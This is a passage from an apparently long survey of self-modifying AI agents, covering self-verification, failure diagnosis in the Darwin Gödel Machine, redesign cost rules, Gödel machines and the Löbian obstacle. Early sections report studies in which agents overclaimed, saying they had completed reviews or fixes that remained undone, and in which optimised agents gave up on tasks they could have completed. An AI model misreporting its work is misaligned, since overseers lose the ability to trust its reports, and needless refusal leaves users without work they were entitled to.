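The model that was best at the tasks was also best at judging them, as the same-skill argument predicts. But Qwen3.5-9B did better than a random choice even when judging its own attempts, so it had a positive generation–verification gap, unlike the smallest models in Song and colleagues' study. It is newer and larger than most of those models, and the logs contain error messages and test output that a bare maths answer lacks. It still made gross mistakes. On one task, it succeeded in one of 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes. GLM-5.2 was the only large model in the comparison, so the results may not hold for other large models.

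Newer models are still overconfident on some tasks, to varying degrees. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on question answering. GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98% confident in nearly all its answers but right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5's confidence was closer to its accuracy. Across all the models tested, 72% of wrong answers had a confidence of at least 80 out of 100.

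Overconfidence also appears in agents' reports on their own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent didn't read every file, and in 80.4% of those runs it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything. In *sudo L7* (2026), a test of difficult software engineering, Claude Opus 5.5 began a report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" although known labelling problems remained.

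An agent's admission of failure may be more reliable than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), researchers asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, then compared the coding agents' final reports with records of what they had done. The records contradicted nine reports that claimed the work was complete, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Kaddour and colleagues found a similar asymmetry, since only 11% of estimates for successful tasks were below 0.3. A self-modifying agent could therefore take its reports of failure fairly seriously, but a lack of such reports would be weak evidence that its design is working.

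### Impossible tasks

An agent may also fail a task because the task is impossible. Such a failure isn't evidence of a flaw in its design, so the agent has to distinguish the task's limits from its own. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making terminal tasks impossible, for example by asking for eleven records when only five existed. An agent running on GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks, but it also stopped for the right reason without making up a result in only 26. Whether an agent that recognises a failure can also repair its cause is a harder question.

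Chen and colleagues then used an automated search to revise the agent's prompts and control logic. When the search rewarded only correct refusals, the score on the 64 impossible tasks rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. A similar search on customer-service tasks produced an agent that did no better on new impossible tasks and completed only 9 of 32 new possible ones, down from 19. When the search also rewarded completing possible tasks, the agent still completed 19 of the 32 and refused none of the 32. An agent learning to recognise its limits therefore needs practice on tasks it can do as well as tasks it can't, or it may start giving up on tasks it could complete.

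## Finding what to change after a failure

An agent that knows it failed a task still has to find the fault before it can fix the fault. If it guesses wrong, it rewrites a part that was working and leaves the real one in place.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Much of the evidence on how well agents diagnose their own failures comes from Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine, whose public logs record which failure prompted each change. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical agent that rewrites itself only when it can prove the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version on a benchmark instead.

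The system keeps an archive of coding agents, starting with one. In each iteration it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few children but giving every agent some chance. It then picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random, although on SWE-bench it sometimes assigns a goal its designers wrote in advance. The reasoning model that proposes the improvement sees the log and the hidden test results, but is instructed to avoid improvements specific to that task. The parent carries out the proposal without seeing the failed task.

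On SWE-bench, a new version first attempts 10 tasks. Versions that do well enough go on to 60, and the strongest to 200. A version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a weak version sometimes leads to a strong one. In the main run, scores dipped twice in the line of descent that led to the best agent.

The system's best score on SWE-bench rose by 30 points, to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, its best score more than doubled, from 14.2% to 30.7%. One useful change let the agent replace a chosen piece of text instead of a whole file. Another made it attempt a task several times and pick the best result. These changes also helped with a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Using that model, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. A single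 run of the system on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent made every edit, so improvements to the agents never improved the editor. The other had no archive, and each working version replaced the one before it. Both ended with lower scores than the full system.

### Whether an edit responds to the failure

Selection alone could have produced these gains, whether or not the diagnoses were any good. To isolate the effect of the diagnosis, He asked whether an edit repairs the failure that prompted it more often than it repairs the parent's other failures. The paper calls the difference directedness. For one edit it is

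d = Y(e) − average of Y over the parent's other failures

where e is the failure shown, and Y is 1 for a task that the new version solves and 0 for one that it fails.

Suppose a parent failed 40 tasks and its child solves 5 of them. If the failure shown is one of the five, d is 1 − 4/39, or about 0.90. If it isn't, d is 0 − 5/39, or about −0.13. If the failure shown has no influence on the edit, it has a 5/40 = 12.5% chance of being among the five, and d averages exactly zero.

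This calculation works only because the system draws the failure at random. If the reasoning model could choose the failure, it might choose easy ones, and new versions would solve those more often even if the edits had nothing to do with them. A randomly drawn failure is on average no easier than the others, so nobody has to estimate how hard each task is. The test also remains valid when earlier results influence which agents become parents, because the system makes a fresh draw every time. The idea comes from an experiment by Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück, published in 1943, on whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or independently of it.

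He found 145 usable edits in six runs on the two benchmarks. If the failure shown had no influence on the edit, about 16.4 of the edits should have repaired it, but only 12 did. The edits repaired 8.3% of the failures shown and 11.6% of the parents' other failures. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −8.2 to +2.0 percentage points, so the lower rate may be due to chance. In the main SWE-bench run, none of the 23 usable edits repaired the failure that prompted it.

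The sample was large enough that, if edits had repaired the failure shown 8 percentage points more often than chance predicts, the test would have detected this about 89% of the time. The edits were also not detectably more likely to repair failures in the same programming language or repository as the one shown.

The proposals suggest one reason. Early in the main run, three failures, in two repositories and from two parents, led to the same proposal to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. That may well be a good idea, but the reasoning model could have proposed it after almost any failure.

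In one goal, the designers told the agent to stop submitting empty fixes, and every resulting version that worked and attempted at least 50 tasks submitted fewer of them. In another, they told it to stop exceeding the amount of text its model can handle at once, and every resulting version that met the same two conditions exceeded it less often. But only 18% of attempts at this second goal produced a version that met those conditions, compared with 40% of other attempts to edit comparable parents. Counting every attempt, neither goal had a clear advantage over the other edits.

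### Rising scores without a diagnosis

The average edit changed the SWE-bench score very little, but selection could raise the best score by 30 points because the effects of individual edits varied so much. He estimates that the true effects of edits in the main run had a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. If these effects follow a bell curve around zero, about one edit in six gains at least 6.4 points, and roughly five of these gains in one line of descent would take an agent from 20% to 50%. The system finds these edits by trying many and building on the versions that score best.

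He's simulation of edits that have no effect on average also included 2,000 simulated runs of each of the two reduced versions of the system.

| SWE-bench run | Average change per edit | Best score, real run | Median best score, simulation | Middle 90% of simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | +1.1 points | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.37–0.65 |
| Original agent makes every edit | −0.7 points | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.31–0.59 |
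| No archive | +0.1 points | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23–0.27 |

The average change of +1.1 points comes from 39 edits and has a standard error of about 1.2, so the true average may be zero or a few points. The simulation of the run without an archive is the weakest of the three tests, because it treats all the variation in that run as measurement noise and was very unlikely to produce a large rise.

Self-editing produced more working agents to select from, though the edits weren't detectably better targeted. When agents edited themselves, 49% of SWE-bench attempts produced a working agent, and the rate rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. When the original agent made every edit, the rate was 33%, and it fell from 42% to 23% as the agents it was editing became less like itself.

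The failures may still have been useful to the reasoning model, despite the lack of directedness. Suppose an editing tool that overwrites whole files contributes equally to all 40 failures. An agent that finds and fixes this fault will repair the failure it was shown about as often as the others, so d will be near zero even though the diagnosis was correct. A correct diagnosis can also lead to an edit that is necessary but not enough to make the task succeed. The edits also came from models released in 2024, and newer ones may do better.

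An agent also cannot target the cause of a failure if it is unable to change that cause. The Darwin Gödel Machine can change its tools and procedures but not its language model. In the main SWE-bench run, about 17% of an agent's failures showed a recognisable sign of a fault in the software around the model, such as an empty fix. Some of the other failures may also have come from that software without leaving such a sign, but any that came from the model would have remained even after a correct diagnosis.

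### Small models that revise their own instructions

He also ran experiments in which he showed the editor the failure directly. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, answered 180 reasoning questions by following a short set of instructions. He then gave it one of the questions it had failed, along with its response and the correct answer, and had it rewrite the instructions. He used two sets of instructions, one sound and one with three planted errors, including a rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten.

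| | Sound instructions | Instructions with planted errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair rate, failure shown | 51.9% | 60.7% |
| Repair rate, other failures | 27.4% | 24.4% |
| Wrong answers repaired, on average | about 10 of 37 | about 21 of 84 |
| Correct answers broken, on average | about 44 of 143 | about 11 of 96 |
| Average change in score | −19.0 points | +5.4 points |

In both cases the edits responded to the failure shown, but on the sound instructions they did much more harm than good. More than half of the broken answers were too long or in the wrong format, and the losses were largest when the model had rewritten the line that controlled length and format. Looser scoring rules removed about half of the loss. With the planted errors, one faulty rule caused many failures, so a single correction could fix the answers to many questions.

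The model's written diagnoses show that an agent can misread a failure even when it has the correct answer. If it assumes its instructions are right, it will look for the fault in how it carried them out. For example, one planted rule required counts to be written in words, so the model answered "five" when the correct answer was "5". In 6 of 12 such cases, the model wrongly concluded that it had not followed the rule. None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem, and two made the faulty rule stricter. The model did better with the rounding rule, which it correctly blamed in 5 of 6 cases.

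A second study kept the failed question the same and varied what the model saw. Qwen3-4B corrected its answer 20.0 points more often after seeing its own failure on that question than after seeing another failure from the same category. For another small model, Phi-4-mini, the difference was 6.7 points, with a confidence interval from −0.6 to +14.0, so there may have been no effect.

This study also measured scores on held-out questions, which played no part in making or choosing the edits. Qwen3-4B gained 2.2 to 4.4 points when its instructions contained a planted error, and lost up to one point when they didn't. Three longer procedures, which revised the instructions repeatedly, gained 13 to 15 points on average by removing the rounding rule, but their average scores changed by at most one point when the instructions were sound.

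### Failures with a common cause

In the same study, He tested an agent that answers questions about a simulated shop by writing short programs. The programs call a library of helper functions, and some versions of the library had planted bugs. One bug made the agent read only the first page of a customer's orders, which made it answer several kinds of question wrongly.

Another failure of the same kind was about as useful to this agent as the failure to be repaired, with repair rates differing by only 0.8 points. A failure of a different kind helped much less. The choice of failure therefore clearly mattered, although the edits would look unresponsive by the measure of directedness because the agent repaired similar failures equally well.

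The agent also improved more when the researcher told it which part to edit. When it could see the relevant failure, it gained 11.2 points on held-out questions if it could edit only the faulty part, and 4.4 points if it could rewrite everything. About half of the unrestricted rewrites left the agent unchanged. The researcher chose the part because they already knew the bugs, so an agent working alone would have to find it first.

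Even with the original library, which had no planted bugs, the agent made systematic mistakes, such as comparing a price in dollars with one in cents. Edits restricted to the relevant part raised its held-out score by 9.8 points. The sound instructions in the other experiments may have contained no comparable fault, although the experiments don't rule one out.

### Comparing failures across tasks and lineages

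One failure rarely shows which other failures share its cause. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that compares several logs before it edits an agent. It builds on the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which is related to the Darwin Gödel Machine and chooses parents by how well their descendants perform. The Huxley–Gödel Machine bases each edit on one failed task. The new system can also compare the same agent's logs from two tasks, or compare its log from one task with the log of an agent from another branch of the archive. These comparisons use existing logs, so they require no extra test runs.

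Comparing attempts at tasks narrows down the possible causes of a failure. Suppose a task needs six parts of the agent to work and one is faulty. After one failure, any of the six could be at fault. If a second task fails because of the same fault and uses only two of those six parts, the fault must be in one of those two. A random guess is then right half the time instead of one time in six. If an agent from another branch solved a task that this agent failed, the parts that work alike in both agents are also less likely to be at fault.

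But two failures can have different causes. The two parts they share may then both be working correctly, and comparing the failures leads the agent away from both faults. Liu and colleagues prove that comparison raises the chance of a correct repair under a simplified model that assumes the comparison is sound. In their simulations, they set the size of this advantage by hand, so the results show how much a better diagnosis would help but not how often comparison provides one.

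The researchers therefore also compared the two systems on real coding tasks. Both systems used the same language model and starting agent, and each had 200 task attempts and 24 edits.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Edits from one failure | Edits that can use comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
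| SWE-bench Pro, after development on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after development on Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The results on the last two benchmarks are the most interesting because neither system developed its agent on those tasks. The older system's agent had learned little that helped on them, while the new system's agent improved by 10 and 13 points. Both systems use the same rule to choose which agents to edit, so selecting among random edits should help them about equally.

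The evidence that comparison caused the improvement is weaker than it looks from the table. On SWE-bench Verified, the systems differ by only three tasks out of 60. The new system also gives extra attention to tasks that some earlier agent has failed, so the two systems differ in more than their edits. When Liu and colleagues removed comparisons between tasks, the Polyglot score fell from 93.2% to 79.7%. Removing only comparisons between branches lowered it to 74.6%, slightly below the older system's 77.9%. Neither kind of comparison did much on its own, and the large gain appeared only with both. The two may work well together, or the best run may have been lucky. The researchers acknowledge that they could afford few independent runs. They also don't report how often an edit fixed the failures that prompted it, so He's test can't settle whether comparison caused the improvement.

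### From the failed step to the faulty part

Some researchers try to find the step where a failed run went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines this as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) explains that this step is hard to find because a run may contain hundreds of steps, language models can be unreliable at judging long runs, and human labels are expensive and often ambiguous. In *DAAF* (2026), Yuan, Liu and colleagues compared five methods on two sets of failed runs. The best method identified the exact step in 48% of runs in one set and 26% in the other.

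An agent can identify the step where an error appeared and still change the wrong part. For example, a search step may work correctly but return an outdated policy because an earlier rule selected the wrong document. The agent could replace the document, the rule or the instructions, but it can't tell which change would help just from knowing where the error appeared.

Yuan and colleagues studied how to choose which part to change in a customer-service agent for a telephone company. They prepared a replacement for each of five parts, including the agent's support procedure and its policy text. They tried different combinations of the replacements on 220 training tasks, for a total of 5,280 runs, and trained a predictor on the results. Then they tested the predictor on 83 new failures, using it to choose a part to replace without trying any replacements first.

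The predictor chose a part whose replacement worked in 80.7% of these failures. A language model that read the full log and a description of each part did so in 41.0%, barely better than the 37.4% expected from a random choice. The agent solved 62.7% of the failed tasks after the predictor's replacements and 35.7% after the language model's. When the researchers removed the evidence about what each replacement does, the system solved only 4.4%, less than the 12% solved by rerunning the unchanged agent.

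The training runs also show why an agent can wrongly conclude that a faulty part works. If a task fails because of two faults, repairing either one leaves it failing, so an agent that tests one repair at a time will conclude that neither part was faulty. Only 11.4% of replacements changed the outcome of a task when made alone, compared with 31.0% when made in combination with others. Tests of single replacements missed 88.5% of the cases in which a part affected a task in some combination.

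The predictor chose among five parts with ready-made replacements in one simulated business. An agent that rewrites its own code has no list of parts to choose from, and it must also write the replacement.

### Finding the cause by experiment

An agent that can run its own tests may need much less help. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had coding agents write programs that ran on their own, such as ones that played an arcade game or managed a simulated online service. The researchers changed the environment until the programs failed, then called the agents back without telling them what had changed. The agents could run their programs in the new environment and revise them.

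OpenAI's coding agent Codex repaired nearly all the failures for which its programs had raised no alarm: 69 of 77 in the arcade game, 37 of 37 in the online service, and 55 of 55 in a program that compiled a daily report. In the arcade game, a description of what had happened was no more useful than a bare alert that something was wrong. Two weaker open models often failed to repair the online service, so access to the environment isn't enough for every agent.

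Codex rarely had the chance to make these repairs unprompted, because the checks it wrote into its programs missed many failures. In the arcade game, one program checked that its submarine picked up each diver it reached. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached another one, so the check never ran and the program raised no alarm as its rescues fell to zero. When the instructions explained that only a failed check would call Codex back, it added checks on the program's overall progress, and the share of missed failures in new programs fell from 69% to 6%.

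The repairs were also specific to each change. Codex found what was wrong in each case, but in the report-writing setting, a repaired program did no better under other changes than before the repair, with 48% of days correct compared with 47%.

These experiments gave the agents unusually good conditions for diagnosis. The programs had worked until the researchers made a single change, so the failures in each new environment had a common cause. The agents could also reproduce the failures and edit the whole program. The Darwin Gödel Machine bases an edit on one failed task, which may have little in common with its other failures, and it can't change its language model. An agent in that position would do better to collect several failures before editing, then run experiments to check whether one fault, in a part it can change, caused them all.

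## Deciding whether a redesign is worth its cost

An agent that has found a fault in its design still has to decide whether the fault is worth repairing. Building a new version takes time and computing power that the agent could use for its tasks, and the new version may be worse.

Suppose each successful task is worth 1, and the agent can build a candidate at a cost of 20. The candidate has a 40% chance of raising the success rate by 0.05 and a 60% chance of lowering it by 0.04. If the agent adopts it without a test, the expected change per task is

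0.4 × 0.05 − 0.6 × 0.04 = −0.004

Over 1,000 remaining tasks, the agent loses 4 from the change and 20 from building it, or 24 in total. Suppose instead that a free test always shows whether the candidate is better. The agent then adopts only better candidates, and its expected gain is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 per task, or 20 over 1,000 tasks. This just offsets the loss from building.

| | 1,000 tasks left | 10,000 tasks left |
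| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the current design | 0 | 0 |
| Build the candidate and adopt it untested | −24 | −60 |
| Build it and test it perfectly for free | 0 | +180 |
| Build it and test it perfectly at a cost of 100 | −100 | +80 |

With a perfect test, a redesign is worth attempting if

N × p × g > C + K

where N is the number of remaining tasks, p is the chance that the candidate is better, g is the gain per task if it is, C is the cost of building and K is the cost of testing. In the example, the agent needs more than 1,000 remaining tasks if the test is free and more than 6,000 if it costs 100.

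This rule doesn't include the agent's current success rate. An agent that solves 30% of its tasks and one that solves 90% should make the same decision if their five numbers are the same. Poor performance matters only because it leaves more room for improvement. An agent that already solves 98% of its tasks can't gain 0.05, while one that loses 0.30 per task compared with the best available policy could gain up to 0.30. Even then, the candidate it can build may gain nothing.

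The rule also limits how much the agent should spend on diagnosis. If a better diagnosis would raise p from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected gain over 10,000 tasks, with a perfect free test, rises from 200 to 300, so the agent could spend up to 100 on the diagnosis. With 1,000 tasks left, it should spend no more than 10.

### The value of computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out the general form of this reasoning in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), which Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, place among the earliest work on metacognition in AI. Russell and Wefald separate computation about a problem from the control of that computation, because an agent with limited resources has to manage how much it computes. The value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve the agent's choice, minus the cost of computing, so a computation that can't change the choice isn't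 worth doing.

Testing a candidate is a computation in this sense. Once the agent in the example has built its candidate, it has spent the 20. With 1,000 tasks left and no test, it should discard the candidate, because adopting it would lose another 4 on average. With a perfect test, it can expect to gain 20, so the test is worth up to 20. If the candidate had a 95% chance of being better, adopting it untested would gain 45.5 and testing it first would gain 47.5. The candidate would be much more valuable, but the test would be worth only 2 because it would rarely change the decision.

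Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation, so the agent could ask whether the estimate is worth making, and so on without end. Designers usually stop this regress with a rough estimate or a fixed rule. The Gödel machine stops it by making the quantity that the agent tries to maximise account for the resources that deliberation uses.

### How the Gödel machine decides

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, divides the machine's program into two parts. One part, which could be any standard learning algorithm, acts in the environment. The other, the proof searcher, looks for rewrites that it can prove worth making. The machine can modify both. Its goal is typically to maximise the expected total reward from the present time t to the end of its life at time T:

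u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

The proof searcher starts with axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. They have to describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the contents of memory
- the machine's own initial code
- the ways in which the environment might respond to its actions
- the rewards and the costs, including the cost of computing
- the utility u that the machine should maximise

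The machine also needs the usual rules of logic, arithmetic and probability. The axioms about the environment can be weak, such as "the environment follows some computable process", or strong enough to predict every event. The axioms can include the machine's own code without being circular, since a program can be written to print itself.

The searcher runs programs that write proofs, rather than going through every possible proof in order of length. It gives each program a share of the time that shrinks as the program gets longer. Suppose there are 16 possible instructions, and a program of 10 instructions could write the required proof in 1,000 steps. That program gets about one trillionth of the time, so the searcher will find the proof within about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps, or 26 days at a billion steps per second. If the program needs 20 instructions, the limit rises to nearly 80 billion years.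 Schmidhuber proves that the search time grows no faster than necessary as problems get harder, but this result doesn't account for constant factors, however large. The machine can reduce these factors by rewriting its searcher, if it can first prove that doing so is worthwhile.

The programs can build proofs only through a small set of instructions that never add an incorrect step. One records the current contents of part of the machine's memory as a theorem, so the machine can use its observations as evidence instead of deducing everything from its initial state.

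The searcher is looking for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

u(switch to the new program at time t₁) > u(don't switch at time t₁)

The time t₁ is slightly in the future, because checking the proof and making the switch take time. If the machine completes the proof soon enough, it switches to the new program, which may overwrite all of the old software, including the proof searcher.

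The right-hand side of the target theorem covers everything the old program would go on to do, including searching for other rewrites and adopting them. Suppose 1,000 tasks remain, and rewrite A would immediately add 0.05 per task but delete the proof searcher, for a total gain of 50. If the old program would find rewrite B after another 200 tasks, and B would add 0.10 per task, waiting would gain 80. The target theorem for A is therefore false, even though A would outperform the current design in a test. If A kept the searcher and could still switch to B after 200 tasks, it would gain 0.05 × 200 + 0.10 × 800 = 90, and the machine would have reason to adopt A.

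Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows almost directly. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine adopts has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative. The optimality is "global" only relative to the machine's utility function, axioms, initial proof searcher, and remaining time and memory. The theorem doesn't imply that the machine will find the best possible program, or even an improvement.

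The proof must also account for how a rewrite affects later rewrites, so the machine doesn't need a second program to evaluate how it improves itself, or a third to evaluate the second.

### Improvements without proofs, and proofs from false axioms

A Gödel machine ignores any improvement that it can't prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and many provable statements would take more time to prove than the machine has left. Schmidhuber replies that if nobody can prove a rewrite useful, people can't do much with it either. But people often adopt unproved improvements after testing them, and the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its scores without proving that its changes were useful.

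The target theorem concerns expected utility, so the machine doesn't have to prove that a change will succeed. In the example with 10,000 tasks, it could prove that building and testing the candidate is worth 180 on average, provided that its axioms and observations imply the 40% chance. It also doesn't have to prove exact values, only which choice is better. In Schmidhuber's example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 pm and the shops close at 8:30. It may be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying to plan the perfect route.

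Finding suitable axioms is the hard part for a coding agent built on a language model. The agent would have to derive the probable effect of a new prompt from a description of the model's billions of parameters and of the tasks that users will send. Someone could add an axiom that asserts the 40% chance, but then the proof's conclusion would be only as reliable as that figure.

If the machine's axioms give the wrong probability that a candidate is better, it can prove that it should make a harmful change. For example, if they imply a 90% chance, it can prove that building the candidate and adopting it untested will gain 21 over 1,000 tasks, when it will actually lose 24 on average. Each step of the proof is correct. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues more generally that agents based on proof must assume prior probabilities for their observations, so their proofs about the environment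 are no more reliable than statistical calculations. A Gödel machine with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior among its axioms could prove that it should never try option B. The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but this doesn't prevent such errors, because consistent axioms can be false.

A false axiom can do even more harm if the machine's observations contradict it. Suppose that under one axiom, pressing a lever always brings a reward, and the machine records a press that brought none. The machine can then prove a contradiction, which in standard logic makes every statement provable, including the target theorem for a disastrous rewrite. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these cases. For example, one unrewarded press doesn't contradict an axiom that sets the probability of a reward at 0.99.

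The machine can replace its axioms or even its utility function, but only if the old ones imply that the replacement is better. A false axiom can therefore influence every later rewrite, including those that might have removed it.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

A different problem arises when the new version will also act on proofs. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that create successors, which then create their own. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* defines tiling as the repeated creation of similar or slightly better versions, and raises the question of how the original agent can trust later ones to keep similar goals.

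Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, and its successor will follow the same rule. The agent could try to check every action the successor will ever take, but it would then have to do all of the successor's thinking in advance. It needs a general assurance that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same logical system T, the agent has to prove within T, for every statement X, that

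if T proves X, then X is true

A consistent agent can't prove that a successor using the same proof system is trustworthy, even though the successor reasons exactly as it does. This limit is called the Löbian obstacle. To prove the successor trustworthy, the agent would have to prove, for every statement X, that if the system proves X, then X is true. By Löb's theorem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states formally, a system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic that can prove this for a given X can also prove X itself. An agent that could prove it for every X could therefore prove that 0 = 1, which would make its proofs worthless.

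The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system. If the agent uses T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses T alone. But that successor can approve only a successor whose system is weaker still. An agent that starts with ten such assumptions, each covering the system below it, loses one per generation and has none left after ten.

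*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine rewriting its own source code can't affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the change. This can affect a Gödel machine if the benefit of a rewrite depends on proofs that the new version will find later. A rewrite is easier to justify if the machine can calculate its benefit without those proofs.

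One way around the obstacle is to limit what the successor may do. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, the successor could serve only as an assistant that looks for proofs, while the original agent takes all the actions. Similarly, a self-modifying machine could forbid itself to rewrite certain parts of its code. For example, it could improve its proof searcher as often as it liked but keep the original proof checker and use it to check every new proof. The machine would not need to trust the searcher, but it could never improve the checker.

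Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle if the agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. Löb's theorem depends on three properties of these logics: the agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes everything it can prove. All three seem reasonable for an ideal reasoner. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the obstacle and argues that they still describe knowledge and belief plausibly.

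An agent that reasons with probabilities may not need the assurance. It could estimate that its successor's proofs are right 99% of the time. If each correct decision gains 10 and each wrong one loses 100, the successor gains 8.9 per decision on average, so the agent can approve it without assuming it is infallible. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoners. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next. The paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility and use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations.

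The Löbian obstacle hasn't held back today's self-modifying agents, because they don't try to prove anything about their successors. They still need a way to decide when to redesign themselves, and most follow a schedule that their designers chose.

### When current systems revise themselves

| System | What starts a redesign | What the agent can't change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gödel machine (theoretical) | A proof that switching is better than waiting | No software is fixed |
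| Darwin Gödel Machine | Each iteration of the loop | Evaluation, choice of parents, the step that proposes improvements |
| Hyperagents | Each iteration of the loop | Evaluation and, in the main experiments, choice of parents |
| ELITE | Each generation | The language model and the checks that a new version runs |
| Organon | The agent's decision after each batch of attempts | The official evaluator and the limit on attempts |

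*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that the agent can also edit the procedure that proposes improvements. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The meta agent has access to earlier evaluation results and the number of iterations left, so it has some of the information needed to judge whether an ambitious change would improve performance in time. But it can't decide against a redesign, because the loop always prompts the chosen parent for a modified version.

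An improvement to the meta agent can help repeatedly, which the simple rule for a single candidate doesn't capture. Suppose it raises the chance that a candidate is better from 0.4 to 0.5. With 10,000 tasks left and a perfect free test, each later candidate is worth 50 more on average. If the agent will build 20 more candidates fairly soon, and their gains add up, the improvement is worth about 1,000, even if it doesn't directly help with any task.

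The experiments give some evidence for this kind of benefit. Hyperagents added persistent memory and records of their own performance, which helped them make later improvements. The researchers also had hyperagents developed on paper review and robotics tasks produce agents for grading answers to Olympiad maths problems. The transferred meta agents were still effective and accounted for nearly all of the benefit of the transfer. Zhang and colleagues caution that these results come from fixed sets of tasks with an unchanging language model, and don't show that improvement would keep accelerating.

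ELITE, which Ren and colleagues described in November 2026, also revises itself in every generation. It first reads its own code and lists limitations to fix, and it keeps the old version if the new one fails basic checks. Because the method always requires a list of limitations, having one is weak evidence that the agent is performing poorly.

ELITE avoids testing candidates on tasks, which can be most of the work of a redesign. Testing seven candidates on 60 tasks, for example, takes 420 attempts. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, ELITE finished 8.8 times as fast as the Darwin Gödel Machine and 3.2 times as fast as the Huxley–Gödel Machine. The Huxley–Gödel Machine scored slightly higher on the same tasks, at 88.3%. The final ELITE agent also solved 73.3% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified and 69.3% on Polyglot without further changes. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed the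 basic checks.

Whether an agent should skip the test depends on how often its changes help. In the example with 1,000 tasks left, adopting the candidate untested is worthwhile only if it has more than a 67% chance of being better. With 10,000 tasks left, the threshold falls to 47%. ELITE's changes were evidently good enough overall, but an agent that never tests its changes can't tell whether they have a 40% or a 70% chance of helping.

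### An agent that chooses the moment

The agent in *Organon* decides how many solutions to try before it reviews its progress. After each batch, it examines the scores, the errors and the history of its search, then continues, revises itself or stops. In experiments on 21 tasks, with up to 100 attempts on each, the agent revised itself between 2 and 22 times per task, with a median of 11.

Some of its reasons were good. On a task to speed up a calculation on a graphics processor, seven of its first eight failures had the same cause, a rule in the test software about an indented import line. Once the agent knew this, it produced a program about 16 times as fast as the standard version. On another task, it measured how quickly different numbers of helper agents produced solutions when working in parallel. Eight helpers produced 0.205 solutions per minute and five produced 0.269, so it went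 back to five. On a third task, it tried a different language model for ten solutions. Generation took more than twice as long and brought no improvement, so it stopped using that model.

On 19 of the 21 tasks, the agent also made more attempts between reviews as its design settled. This fits the value of computation, since another review is worth less when it is unlikely to change what the agent does.

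The timing data are weaker evidence for revision than they seem. On 14 tasks, at least 70% of the total improvement came after the first revision. But the agent usually made that revision after about four attempts, with some 96 still to come. A search that never revised itself might also have made most of its progress in those later attempts. On seven tasks, no solution beat the starting program until after the first revision, but the agent had made at most eight attempts by then.

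On other tasks, nearly all of the improvement came before the agent made any revisions. When packing 26 circles into a square, it made 99% of its total improvement in the eight attempts before its first revision. On a task about placing models on computers, it reached its final score within six attempts, and its two later revisions didn't raise it. Three competing systems reached the same score.

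Organon did better than those three systems on all ten programming-contest tasks, with the same main language model and the same limit on attempts. But it differed from them in both what it could revise and when, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing when to revise. The paper also analyses only one run per task and makes no claim about how much any single revision helped.

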